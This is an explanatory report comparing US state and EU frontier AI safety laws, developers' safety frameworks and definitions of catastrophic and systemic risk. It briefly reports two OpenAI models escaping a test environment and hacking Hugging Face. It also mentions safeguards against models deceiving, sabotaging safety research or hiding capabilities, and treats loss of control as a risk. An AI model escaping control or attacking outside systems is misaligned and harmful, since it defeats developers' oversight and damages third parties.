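# Risk assessment, red-teaming, incident response and board oversight: what the law requires of frontier AI developers

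## The frontier AI laws and the companies they bind

A frontier AI law places safety duties on the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, the kind that run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all adopted one since 2024. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) both take effect on 1 January 2027, though the two heaviest duties in the Illinois act start a year later. Article 55 of the EU AI Act has applied to the makers of the largest models since 2 August 2025. The United States has no federal frontier AI law.

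The three state laws rely on disclosure. A large developer must write down how it deals with the risk of a catastrophe, publish the document, and then follow it. The statute lists the topics to cover, and the company decides what to write about each. The EU Act instead requires developers to test their models and reduce the risks, and a voluntary code gives the details. Summaries of these laws often confuse a requirement to do something with a requirement to explain how one does it.

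### The veto and the report that followed

Before lawmakers turned to disclosure, the California legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required developers of large models, and the companies that supply the computing power to train them, to put safeguards in place against catastrophic harm. It would also have created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee this work. The law firm ZwillGen lists other requirements that the bill's successor, SB 53, left out, including safety procedures before training began, annual outside audits, incident reports within 72 hours and the ability to shut a model down completely. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025) reports that critics called the shutdown requirement technically infeasible.

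Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, although he conceded most of the case for legislating. Newsom (2024) wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, that developers had to adopt safety protocols, and that a California-only law might well be warranted if Congress did nothing. He objected to the bill's use of the cost and quantity of computation to decide which models it covered. He thought this would give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not distinguish between models used in high-risk settings and those used for routine tasks. He wrote that any replacement had to be based on empirical evidence and science.

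That demand is hard to meet when the harm in question has not happened yet. Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, to address the problem, and their working group reported in June 2025. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any particular bill. It broadened what counts as evidence to include modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and the history of other industries, as well as observed harms. It also found the AI industry opaque in key areas, with no settled norms for what developers should make public. It therefore recommended a "trust but verify" policy, under which developers would publish information about their systems and safety practices, and outside evaluators, legally protected whistleblowers and officials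 who receive incident reports would be able to check it.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) later framed the reasoning as a dilemma. AI changes so fast that a legislature acting early may entrench rules that do not work, while one that waits may leave the public exposed. A disclosure law produces evidence in the meantime that later laws can use.

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after the veto. The preamble of the statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, cites the working group's report. It also finds that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. The law therefore largely makes an existing practice compulsory. Its "verify" provisions are more limited than the motto suggests. The statute protects whistleblowers and requires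 incident reports. A duty to retain an outside evaluator was added to the bill in July 2025 but removed before the final text, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) from the Washington think tank CSIS.

### New York's two texts, and Illinois

New York's legislature had passed a tougher bill in June 2025. The original RAISE Act, sponsored by state senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, barred a large developer from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required an annual independent audit. Governor Kathy Hochul responded with a proposal that copied SB 53 almost word for word, City & State (2025) reported, and legislative leaders then negotiated to restore some of the bill's strength. Hochul signed the original text in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. The amendment, S8828, became law on 27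 March 2026. It repeals the December article and replaces it with a new one.

Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two versions of New York's law, shows that the later one dropped the ban on risky deployment, the audit requirement and the whistleblower section. New York is still stricter than California in places. It allows 72 hours for an incident report where California allows 15 days, and it sets a higher ceiling on penalties for repeat violations. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the law and can write rules under it, including rules that require further reporting or publication. No California agency has comparable power. A California framework must describe how the company "approaches" each of ten listed topics, while a New York one must describe "in detail" how the company "handles"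 them. Whether New York's wording produces fuller documents will depend a good deal on the new office.

Descriptions of the New York law, even by specialists, sometimes rely on an outdated version, so it is worth checking which text they use. The December 2025 version set its bar for harm at 100 or more deaths or serious injuries and defined a frontier model partly by computing costs of more than $100 million. The text that takes effect in 2027, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, lowers the bar to more than 50 people, the same as California's, and has no compute-cost test. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a memorandum from the law firm Skadden (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), still attributes both old tests to New York, although it was written after the Illinois signing in July 2026.

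Governor JB Pritzker's signature on 6 July made Illinois the third state with such a law. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies California's definitions almost line for line, matches New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and restores the yearly independent audit that both states had dropped. From 1 January 2027, developers must publish transparency reports with their new models and report critical safety incidents. The whistleblower and registration provisions take effect the same day. The duty to publish and follow a framework begins on 1 January 2028. The audit duty also begins then, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large, if that is later.

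In 2027, Illinois will require a large developer's transparency report to summarise the risk assessments made under its framework, but will not yet require the developer to have a framework. Companies will presumably refer to the one they already publish for California.

Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, says in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the common template is now a de facto national standard because developers release their models nationwide. That seems right for the requirements the states share, since developers won't train a separate model for each state. But the states still differ on audits, whistleblowers and deadlines, and a company has to comply with each state's rules.

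### The EU Act and its Code of Practice

Article 55 covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the developer's four duties: to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure against digital and physical intrusion. The Act is rather vague about how to carry out these duties.

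The European Commission therefore released a Code of Practice on 10 July 2025, with chapters on transparency, on copyright, and on safety and security. The Safety and Security chapter is the one that puts flesh on Article 55. It describes a loop that a developer runs before each major release decision:

1. Identify the systemic risks the model might pose, and write scenarios for how each could come about.
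2. Analyse each risk, using model evaluations and other evidence, and estimate its likelihood and severity.
3. Compare the estimates with acceptance criteria that the developer set in advance.
4. If a risk is too high, add mitigations and go round again.

The European regime most resembles the American ones in letting the developer choose the acceptance criteria. CSET defends this arrangement on the grounds that criteria written down in advance are hard to loosen just before a launch. The regimes differ in who can read the results. In the EU, a signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework and, for each model, a Model Report that goes in confidence to the EU AI Office, the Commission body in charge of these rules. It has to publish summaries only in limited circumstances. California requires the company to publish its framework and risk summaries on its website, subject to redaction. The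 EU arrangement may therefore give officials far more information than California's does, but the public somewhat less.

Companies bound by Article 55 must comply with it whether or not they sign the Code, which is voluntary. Signing changes how they prove compliance. CSET describes a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will take adherence to the Code as showing compliance with the Act, which reduces paperwork and increases legal certainty. The European Commission is more modest, saying on its page about the Code that providers "can rely on" the safety chapter to comply. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that doesn't sign must demonstrate compliance by other means.

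Most large Western developers signed the Code, and the Commission's list includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI, which makes the Grok models, signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show compliance on transparency and copyright in its own way. Meta refused the whole Code, complaining that it set Europe "down the wrong path", and TechInformed found no Chinese company among the signatories. Article 55 still binds non-signatories such as Meta, but the AI Office must judge their safety measures without an agreed standard.

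Enforcement begins later than the duties. Hill (2025) reported in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that, under the timetable when the Code came out, the AI Office could enforce the rules against new models from August 2026 and against models already on the market from August 2027.

### Which models and which companies

Coverage under the state laws turns on two numbers, one for the model and one for the company.

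The laws define a foundation model as an AI model that is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A **frontier model** is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or a hundred trillion trillion basic calculations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (further training through trial and reward) or other material modification by the developer.

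Suppose a company spends 7 × 10^25 operations on first training and another 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. Neither stage reaches the line alone, but the law adds them:

7 × 10^25 + 4 × 10^25 = 1.1 × 10^26 > 10^26

A model trained with enough computing power to meet the legal threshold is a frontier model, and its maker is a frontier developer. In California and New York, a company may become a frontier developer on the first day of training, because starting a training run with the intention of using that much computing power is enough.

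A **large frontier developer** is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is any company that controls the developer, that the developer controls, or that has the same controlling owner. If the developer in the example took in $400 million last year and a sister company took in $200 million, their combined $600 million makes the developer large, even if the sister company's business has nothing to do with AI.

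The law's requirements depend on the developer's size. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents and publish a basic transparency report for each new model, including details such as its release date and intended uses. Large developers must also publish and follow a framework, summarise their risk assessments in the transparency report, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of their models.

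The EU sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, and has no revenue test. The model in the example would have crossed that threshold one-seventh of the way through its initial training. The AI Office can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges that the model poses systemic risk.

Using estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the size of AI models, CSIS found three models above the American threshold of 10^26 operations as of May 2026: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. About fifteen more fell between the European and American thresholds. On those figures, the state laws would bind only xAI and OpenAI. The count is a weak guide to who is covered today because it omits models released since May and relies on outside estimates, since only developers know their own totals. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year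 whether to update the definitions, and must consider whether outsiders can verify who falls under them.

SB 53 therefore still uses the quantity of computation as a test, which Newsom attacked in 2024. SB 1047 combined the same 10^26 figure with a test of training cost, which SB 53 replaced with one of company revenue. A small, specialised and dangerous model escapes SB 53 much as it would have escaped SB 1047. The legislature more or less admits this in its findings, which say that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that more legislation may then be needed. A reasonable defence is that a crude threshold does less damage when the duties behind it are light. A company wrongly caught by SB 53 has to write documents and follow them, whereas SB 1047 would have required it to build a shutdown system. Bommasani and colleagues had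 called thresholds imperfect but necessary, and advised the state to be ready to replace the metric as well as the number.

Fixed thresholds also give companies a reason to stay just below them. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports a concern that developers will keep their training runs slightly under 10^26 operations or structure their business to keep revenue under $500 million. The affiliate rule blocks the simplest way to avoid the revenue threshold, which is to house the AI work in a subsidiary with little revenue. The state laws do not prevent developers from keeping training runs just under the compute threshold.

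### Registration statements and fees

New York and Illinois, unlike California, bar a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, even in part, unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. Developers file the statement with the new office in the Department of Financial Services in New York and with the state's emergency management agency in Illinois.

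The two statutes require nearly identical disclosures. The company must give every name under which it does business, the addresses of its headquarters and each office in the state, and three contact people, the first of whom answers official inquiries. A privately held developer must also list everyone who owns 5% or more of it or did so in the past five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the developer need only list holders of 50% or more, so many publicly traded companies will have no owners to list. New York requires renewal every two years and Illinois every year. In both states, the company must renew sooner if ownership of the model is transferred or the information changes materially.

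The fees cover the cost of administering the laws. Each large developer pays a pro rata share, and in Illinois it also pays a share of any deficit from earlier years. Neither statute specifies whether the shares depend on revenue, number of models, simply a head count or something else. A company that fails to file, or leaves false information uncorrected, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing, and the regulator can also recover unpaid fees.

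The statutes do not require a developer to pass a safety test before it files, so filing is not a licence, though it resembles one. Both regulators must publish the names of the companies that have filed, so from 2027 the public will have an official list of large frontier developers. This by-product may be more useful than the filing itself, since outside estimates of computing power cannot provide such a list.

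### What each law commands

The table compares the regimes on five elements of a safety programme. "Act" means the law requires the developer to carry out the element. "Description" means the law requires the developer to describe its approach, and the three states also require it to follow that approach. "Silent" means the law contains neither requirement.

None of the three state texts mentions red-teaming, the deliberate attempt to make a model or its safeguards fail, and none prescribes a board structure. Illinois comes closest to prescribing one, because its auditors must assess whether the company has designated senior personnel to implement the law and given them enough power to do so. California and Illinois require large developers to share anonymous employee reports with officers and directors every quarter. In the audit row, an audit means an outside check on whether the company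 has met its obligations, not a description of how the company uses outsiders to test its models.

| Element | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as replaced | Illinois SB 315 | EU Article 55 and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Description, plus a published summary of the results | Description "in detail", plus a published summary of the results | Description from 2028; published summary of the results from 2027 | Act |
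| Red-teaming | Silent | Silent | Silent | Act: Article 55 requires adversarial testing |
| Incident reporting | Act | Act | Act | Act |
| Board oversight | Description of internal governance; act only for quarterly employee reports | Description of internal governance | Description of internal governance from 2028; act only for quarterly employee reports | Article 55 silent; the Code has signatories assign responsibility for risk within the company |
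| Audit | Silent | Silent | Act, yearly from 2028 | Article 55 silent; the Code calls for outside model evaluators, with exceptions |

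## The published safety framework and the duty to follow it

The American laws regulate AI safety mainly through a document that the company itself writes. Section 22757.12(a) of California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously ..." a frontier AI framework (AGORA, *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025). New York's law uses the same words. CSIS finds the same requirement in bills from Michigan and Massachusetts and sees an emerging consensus around it.

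The duty to comply turns the promises in a company's framework into legal obligations. Suppose a company promises that an outside laboratory will test every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. SB 53 does not require this test, so a company that never promised it could lawfully skip it. But a company that made the promise and then released a model without the test would break the law, and the attorney general could sue for a penalty.

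### The ten topics

A California framework has to describe how the company approaches each of ten topics, namely how it:

1. builds national standards, international standards and industry best practice into the framework;
2. sets capability thresholds, in several tiers if it likes, and assesses whether a model has reached one;
3. applies safeguards in response to what those assessments show;
4. reviews the assessments and the safeguards before it decides to release a model or to use it extensively inside the company;
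5. uses outsiders to assess the risks and to check whether the safeguards work;
6. updates the framework, and decides when a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report;
7. protects the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine a model's output) from theft or tampering by outsiders or its own staff;
8. identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
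9. organises its internal governance so that staff carry out all of the above;
10. assesses and manages catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets round the controls on it.

SB 53 sets no minimum standard for any of these. For instance, a company must explain how it chooses its capability thresholds, but the law does not limit how high they can be.

The text from the New York State Senate lists the same ten topics as California's law, nearly word for word, but its stricter wording, "in detail" and "handles", could still lead to a fuller document. For the protection of model weights, a company in California might comply by stating that it restricts access to staff who need it. In New York it would presumably also have to state who grants the access and how the company notices misuse. "Handles" also suggests current practice, while California's "approaches"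 could cover a general attitude.

The two standards may converge anyway. If a company writes a single framework for all the states, which seems likely, it will have to meet New York's standard. California's duty to comply would then cover the extra detail New York requires, because it applies to everything in the published framework.

### Changes, redactions and false statements

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material modification, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The statute does not define "material". No official has to approve the change or the justification, so a company may weaken a safeguard if it publishes and justifies the change.

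Because a developer has 30 days to publish a change, it could change a rule on the first of the month, release a model under the new rule on the tenth, and publish the change with its reasons on the thirtieth. Until then, the public would be reading a framework that the company no longer followed. The more sensible interpretation is that a company must follow the version on its website until it replaces it, but the statute does not state this explicitly.

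Companies may redact what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it. They must also keep the full text for five years, so an investigator can ask for it later.

SB 53 also bars every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they are following their framework. The law exempts a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. This exception would not protect an executive who honestly but carelessly announced that the company had finished its safety tests.

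The transparency report applies the framework to a particular model. A developer must publish it no later than when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must include its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on those uses. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. A system card, the technical document that companies already publish with new models, meets these requirements if it contains all this information.

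Release triggers the report, so a model still in training does not need one. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to extend the law to models in training. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* connects the request to an incident in July, when two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That incident did not trigger any disclosure rule. One expert told Fortune (2026) that a stricter law might also help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors.

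### The European framework

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice write a comparable document, the Safety and Security Framework. The Code's requirements for its contents, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, are much more detailed. The framework must be "state-of-the art", which the glossary defines as going beyond best practice. The company must justify its criteria for judging a risk acceptable, outline the safeguards it would need at each level of risk, and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its models has reached so far.

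The largest difference between the Code and SB 53 is that Measure 4.2 of the Code allows a signatory to go on developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. SB 53 has no such rule and only requires a company in California to describe how it reviews its safeguards before a release. The company may then release the model whatever the result, unless its own framework forbids it.

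The Code is also stricter about revisions. Every update, material or not, needs a changelog explaining what changed and why. At least once every 12 months after a model reaches the market, the company must assess whether its framework is still adequate and whether the company has followed it, and record each departure with the reasons. California's yearly review does not have to cover compliance. Under the Code, the company must send the AI Office unredacted copies of the framework and every update within five business days. It must publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

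### The argument for binding companies to their own rules

Letting companies write the rules that bind them looks odd at first. Ziosi and colleagues explain that SB 53 trusts the companies to design their own practices because they hold much of the technical expertise. The full argument has three premises:

1. Developers know more than legislators do about the risks of their models and about what reduces them, so they are best placed to write the rules.
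2. Publication lets rivals, researchers and officials compare the rules, which puts pressure on any company whose rules are weak.
3. Legal force stops a company from quietly dropping a rule once it becomes expensive.

If all three hold, a law like SB 53 will produce rules that are better informed than those written directly into a statute and more binding than a voluntary pledge.

The claim about expertise is largely true, but the company that knows the risks best is also the one burdened by strict rules, and it can protect itself by writing vaguely. When Anthropic, the maker of Claude, endorsed SB 53, it said the law should require developers to give more detail about their tests and safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues treat the right level of detail as something California still has to decide.

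Some of the vagueness reflects real ignorance, which would have made a precise rule hard to write honestly. Anthropic (2026) reported that its capability thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not show that the risk is high. The company supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time the trial finished.

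Publication helps outsiders compare what companies promise, but it is much less help in finding out what they do. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group ARI, argues that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Comparison can also lower standards if a company treats a rival's weaker rules as a reason to relax its own.

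When Anthropic published its plan for complying with SB 53, it wrote that the law ensures companies cannot abandon their commitments "quietly later" as models improve or competition grows. That is accurate, but the case for legal force depends a good deal on the word "quietly", because a company can still abandon its commitments openly. It can also weaken a rule shortly before the rule would apply, without breaking a promise.

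Legal force also makes promises risky. In October 2024, when its safety policy was purely voluntary, Anthropic published a list of the ways it had fallen short of that policy. For example, it had completed a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and its new policy extended the interval to six months. If the original deadline had been part of a framework under SB 53, the same admission would have been evidence of a violation. A cautious lawyer would advise the company to leave such deadlines out of its framework, and perhaps to stop publishing such lists.

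### What companies changed in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, five months before Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI loosened its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. The framework had ruled out releasing any model with more than a "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that, after the revision, the company would consider releasing even a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* attributes the change to growing competitive pressure and adds that OpenAI promised to make any such adjustment cautiously.

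Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) required a model that passed a capability threshold to have the safeguards of the next AI Safety Level. The company first activated the third level, ASL-3, in May 2025. On 14 May it also amended the policy so that ASL-3 security no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders or any insider working under a state's influence. The previous version had excluded only the most sophisticated state-influenced insiders. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change on the grounds that people seeking help with weapons would be more likely to defeat the model's safeguards than steal its weights, and that few employees could carry out such a theft. This reasoning is plausible, but the timing makes it hard to tell whether Anthropic narrowed the requirement because of this analysis or because compliance was difficult.

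The largest retreat came after SB 53 took effect. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. It separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and describes many of those plans as public goals instead of "hard commitments".

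In its published justification, Anthropic described a collective action problem. If one careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. Anthropic also said that governments had been slow to act and that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases, both involving models that could automate AI research. It will delay if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless competitor, which is the situation Anthropic considers likely. In other cases, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

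In exchange, version 3.0 introduced Risk Reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. The reports explain why the company thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by an Anthropic employee in a personal capacity, argued that the company had always been free to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. A commenter replying to it on the forum LessWrong said that the old policy had been presented as unconditional, so making it conditional was a massive change. They can both be right, since the policy did contain the warning but many readers still took the pause as a promise.

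SB 53 probably did not restrain this retreat, because Anthropic keeps its SB 53 framework separate from the RSP. In December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for the statute and said that the RSP would remain voluntary. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) describes the framework as the first such plan from a major AI company. If the RSP falls outside the statute, SB 53 did not require Anthropic to justify dropping the pause, although it published a long justification. The attorney general might argue that the RSP is also covered, since the statute defines a framework broadly as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks. Anthropic could respond by citing a footnote in the RSP that gives "catastrophic risk" its plain meaning and leaves the statutory definition to other documents. Either way,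 the ban on misleading statements applies to both documents, because it covers whatever a developer says about managing catastrophic risk.

Anthropic revised the RSP four more times by July 2026, tightening some requirements and loosening others. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, request outside reviews of Risk Reports. Version 3.4 reduced the number of employees who must see the full reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200, because some of the material was too sensitive to share more widely. It also required Anthropic to disclose when it redacts the public version. The RSP commits the company to publish each new version by the day it takes effect, which is stricter than California's 30-day deadline.

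OpenAI's framework had a more visible effect in August 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in an unreleased model called Astra and would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. OpenAI then disclosed that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls this the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety concerns. Fortune also writes that OpenAI had determined Astra to be a critical risk, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says only that preliminary evidence suggested Astra "may meet" the threshold.

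This is the best evidence that a self-written rule can change what a company does. It is weaker evidence for the law, since the rule predates SB 53 and OpenAI might have paused without it. Anthropic said the same month that its most capable models would need no pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced it was rewriting the framework when it disclosed the pause. One change at the time clearly tightened the rules. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* describes new monitoring that adds roughly 20% to computing costs and is now mandatory for the most capable training runs. A rewrite right after a rule has first forced a company to stop could improve the rule or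 remove it. SB 53 requires the company to publish its reasons, which at least lets outsiders judge which has happened.

### The Midas Project's allegation

In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in breach of its own framework. Fortune (2026) reported that the framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their true capabilities. OpenAI had treated the model as high-risk, but the Midas Project said the company did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before releasing it.

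The Midas Project reads the requirement for extra safeguards as applying whenever cyber risk is high. OpenAI replied that this reading was wrong, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It pointed to the safety report published with the model, which says the safeguards are needed only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods.

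The ambiguity may help OpenAI against a charge of misleading the public, because a company that sincerely and reasonably read its framework this way could rely on the good-faith exception. But that exception covers only statements, and the duty to comply has no equivalent exception. If a court preferred the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI's honest belief in its own reading would not obviously excuse the release.

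If OpenAI's clarification only explained what the framework had always meant, the company did not have to publish anything more. If it narrowed the requirement, it was arguably a material modification, and OpenAI should have published a revised framework with a justification. The statute gives no test for telling a clarification from a change, and the company is the first to judge which one it has made.

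No public ruling or penalty appears to have followed. The Midas Project could make the allegation only because OpenAI had written a rule specific enough for outsiders to check. If the framework had promised "appropriate safeguards" for high-risk models, the group would have had very little to allege.

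## Which harms count as catastrophic or systemic risk

In California, New York and Illinois, a company's framework has to cover only **catastrophic risk**, which the three statutes define in virtually identical terms, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. If a harm falls outside that definition, the company need not set a capability threshold for it, plan safeguards against it or publish an assessment of it. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must instead cover **systemic risk**, a looser term that includes more kinds of harm and sets no minimum number of deaths or dollars in damage.

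### The American definition

The definition in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) is one long sentence with five conditions, and a risk must meet all of them:

1. The risk is foreseeable and material.
2. By developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, the company would materially contribute to the harm.
3. The harm is the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property.
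4. The harm comes from a single incident.
5. In that incident the model does one of three things. It gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it commits a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft with no meaningful human oversight; or it evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition concerns risk, so a company can have a catastrophic risk even if no one has died. It has to judge whether harm on this scale could foreseeably happen. The statute does not set a probability at which a risk becomes "material" or define "foreseeable", "serious injury" or "single incident".

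Deaths and serious injuries are added together, so an attack that kills 20 people and seriously injures 31 reaches the threshold. Property loss is a separate test. An attack that seriously injures exactly 50 people and destroys exactly $1 billion of property meets neither test. Property can be intangible, so it presumably includes stolen cryptocurrency. The statute does not make clear whether lost income counts as a loss of property. For example, shops might lose billions in sales if a cyberattack shut down a payment network for a week.

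Whether human direction rules out a risk depends on the kind of attack. The risk still counts if a terrorist directs every step of using a model to make a nerve agent, but not if the terrorist directs the model in an attack on a power grid.

A model's escape from control counts only if it could lead to deaths or damage on the required scale. The OpenAI models that broke out and hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 behaved roughly as the definition describes, but whether the episode revealed a catastrophic risk depends on how much harm similar behaviour could foreseeably do. Tricking a model into ignoring its safety training probably does not count as escape from control, because the definition refers to a model evading control, not a user.

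### What the states exclude

The texts from the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly contain the same four exclusions as California's. The most important one lets a company disregard the risk from information its model gives out if the public can already get that information "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. This exclusion covers a recipe from a chemistry textbook but not one available only from a rival's chatbot, so two companies cannot each claim it by citing the other's model.

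The exclusion for public information is harder to apply when a model gathers facts from forty published papers and arranges them into working instructions, because the instructions may not be public even though every fact is. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 analysis, *SB 53*, ties the definition to "marginal risk", the danger a model adds beyond that of older technology. The committee gives the example of deadly pathogens. A search engine might lead someone to information about them, whereas a frontier model can synthesise that information and guide the user through making one. On that reasoning, the exclusion doesn't cover the assembled instructions, and the risk counts.

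The states also exclude lawful federal government activity. A company therefore need not treat lawful use of its model by the U.S. military as a catastrophic risk, however many people that use might kill. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Princeton researcher Luskin (2025) objects that lawful federal activity can still be deadly, as the atomic tests in Nevada were. The exclusion does not cover unlawful federal conduct, state agencies or foreign governments.

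Another exclusion covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute. This adds little, because the definition already requires a material contribution, but it may reassure developers whose models other companies build into their products.

A fall in the value of shares does not count as a loss of property. If a model steals $300 million from a bank and the bank's shares then lose $4 billion, only the $300 million counts. Without this rule, a much smaller theft from a large listed company could exceed the $1 billion threshold.

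### Systemic risk in the EU

The EU defines a systemic risk by three essential characteristics, according to the Code's Appendix 1, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces. The risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can also spread at scale through the businesses that build on the model and the people who use it.

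The appendix then specifies four risks that every signatory must examine:

1. **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks:** the model enables attacks or accidents, for instance by making such weapons much easier for malicious people to obtain.
2. **Loss of control:** humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
3. **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
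4. **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

The first three EU categories overlap with the American list, but each is broader. The EU includes accidents, such as a laboratory following a model's advice and accidentally releasing a pathogen meant for vaccine research, while the American definition covers only weapons. The EU also counts cyberattacks that humans direct, and it treats loss of control as a risk to examine even if nobody can say how many people it might kill. Manipulation has no American counterpart.

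The list required more of companies than they were doing at the time. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) reported that no company's framework dealt comprehensively with all four risks. Anthropic's policy did not address manipulation, and Meta's framework left out loss of control.

These four risks are a minimum. Measure 2.1 of the Code also requires each signatory to search for others, in three steps:

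1. The company lists risks of five broad types: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must draw on a set of examples that includes major accidents, public mental health, privacy, economic security, concentration of power and even "non-human welfare".
2. It analyses where each risk comes from and what it is like, including how fast the harm could unfold, whether anyone could reverse it and whether a few people could cause it.
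3. It decides which of the listed risks are systemic.

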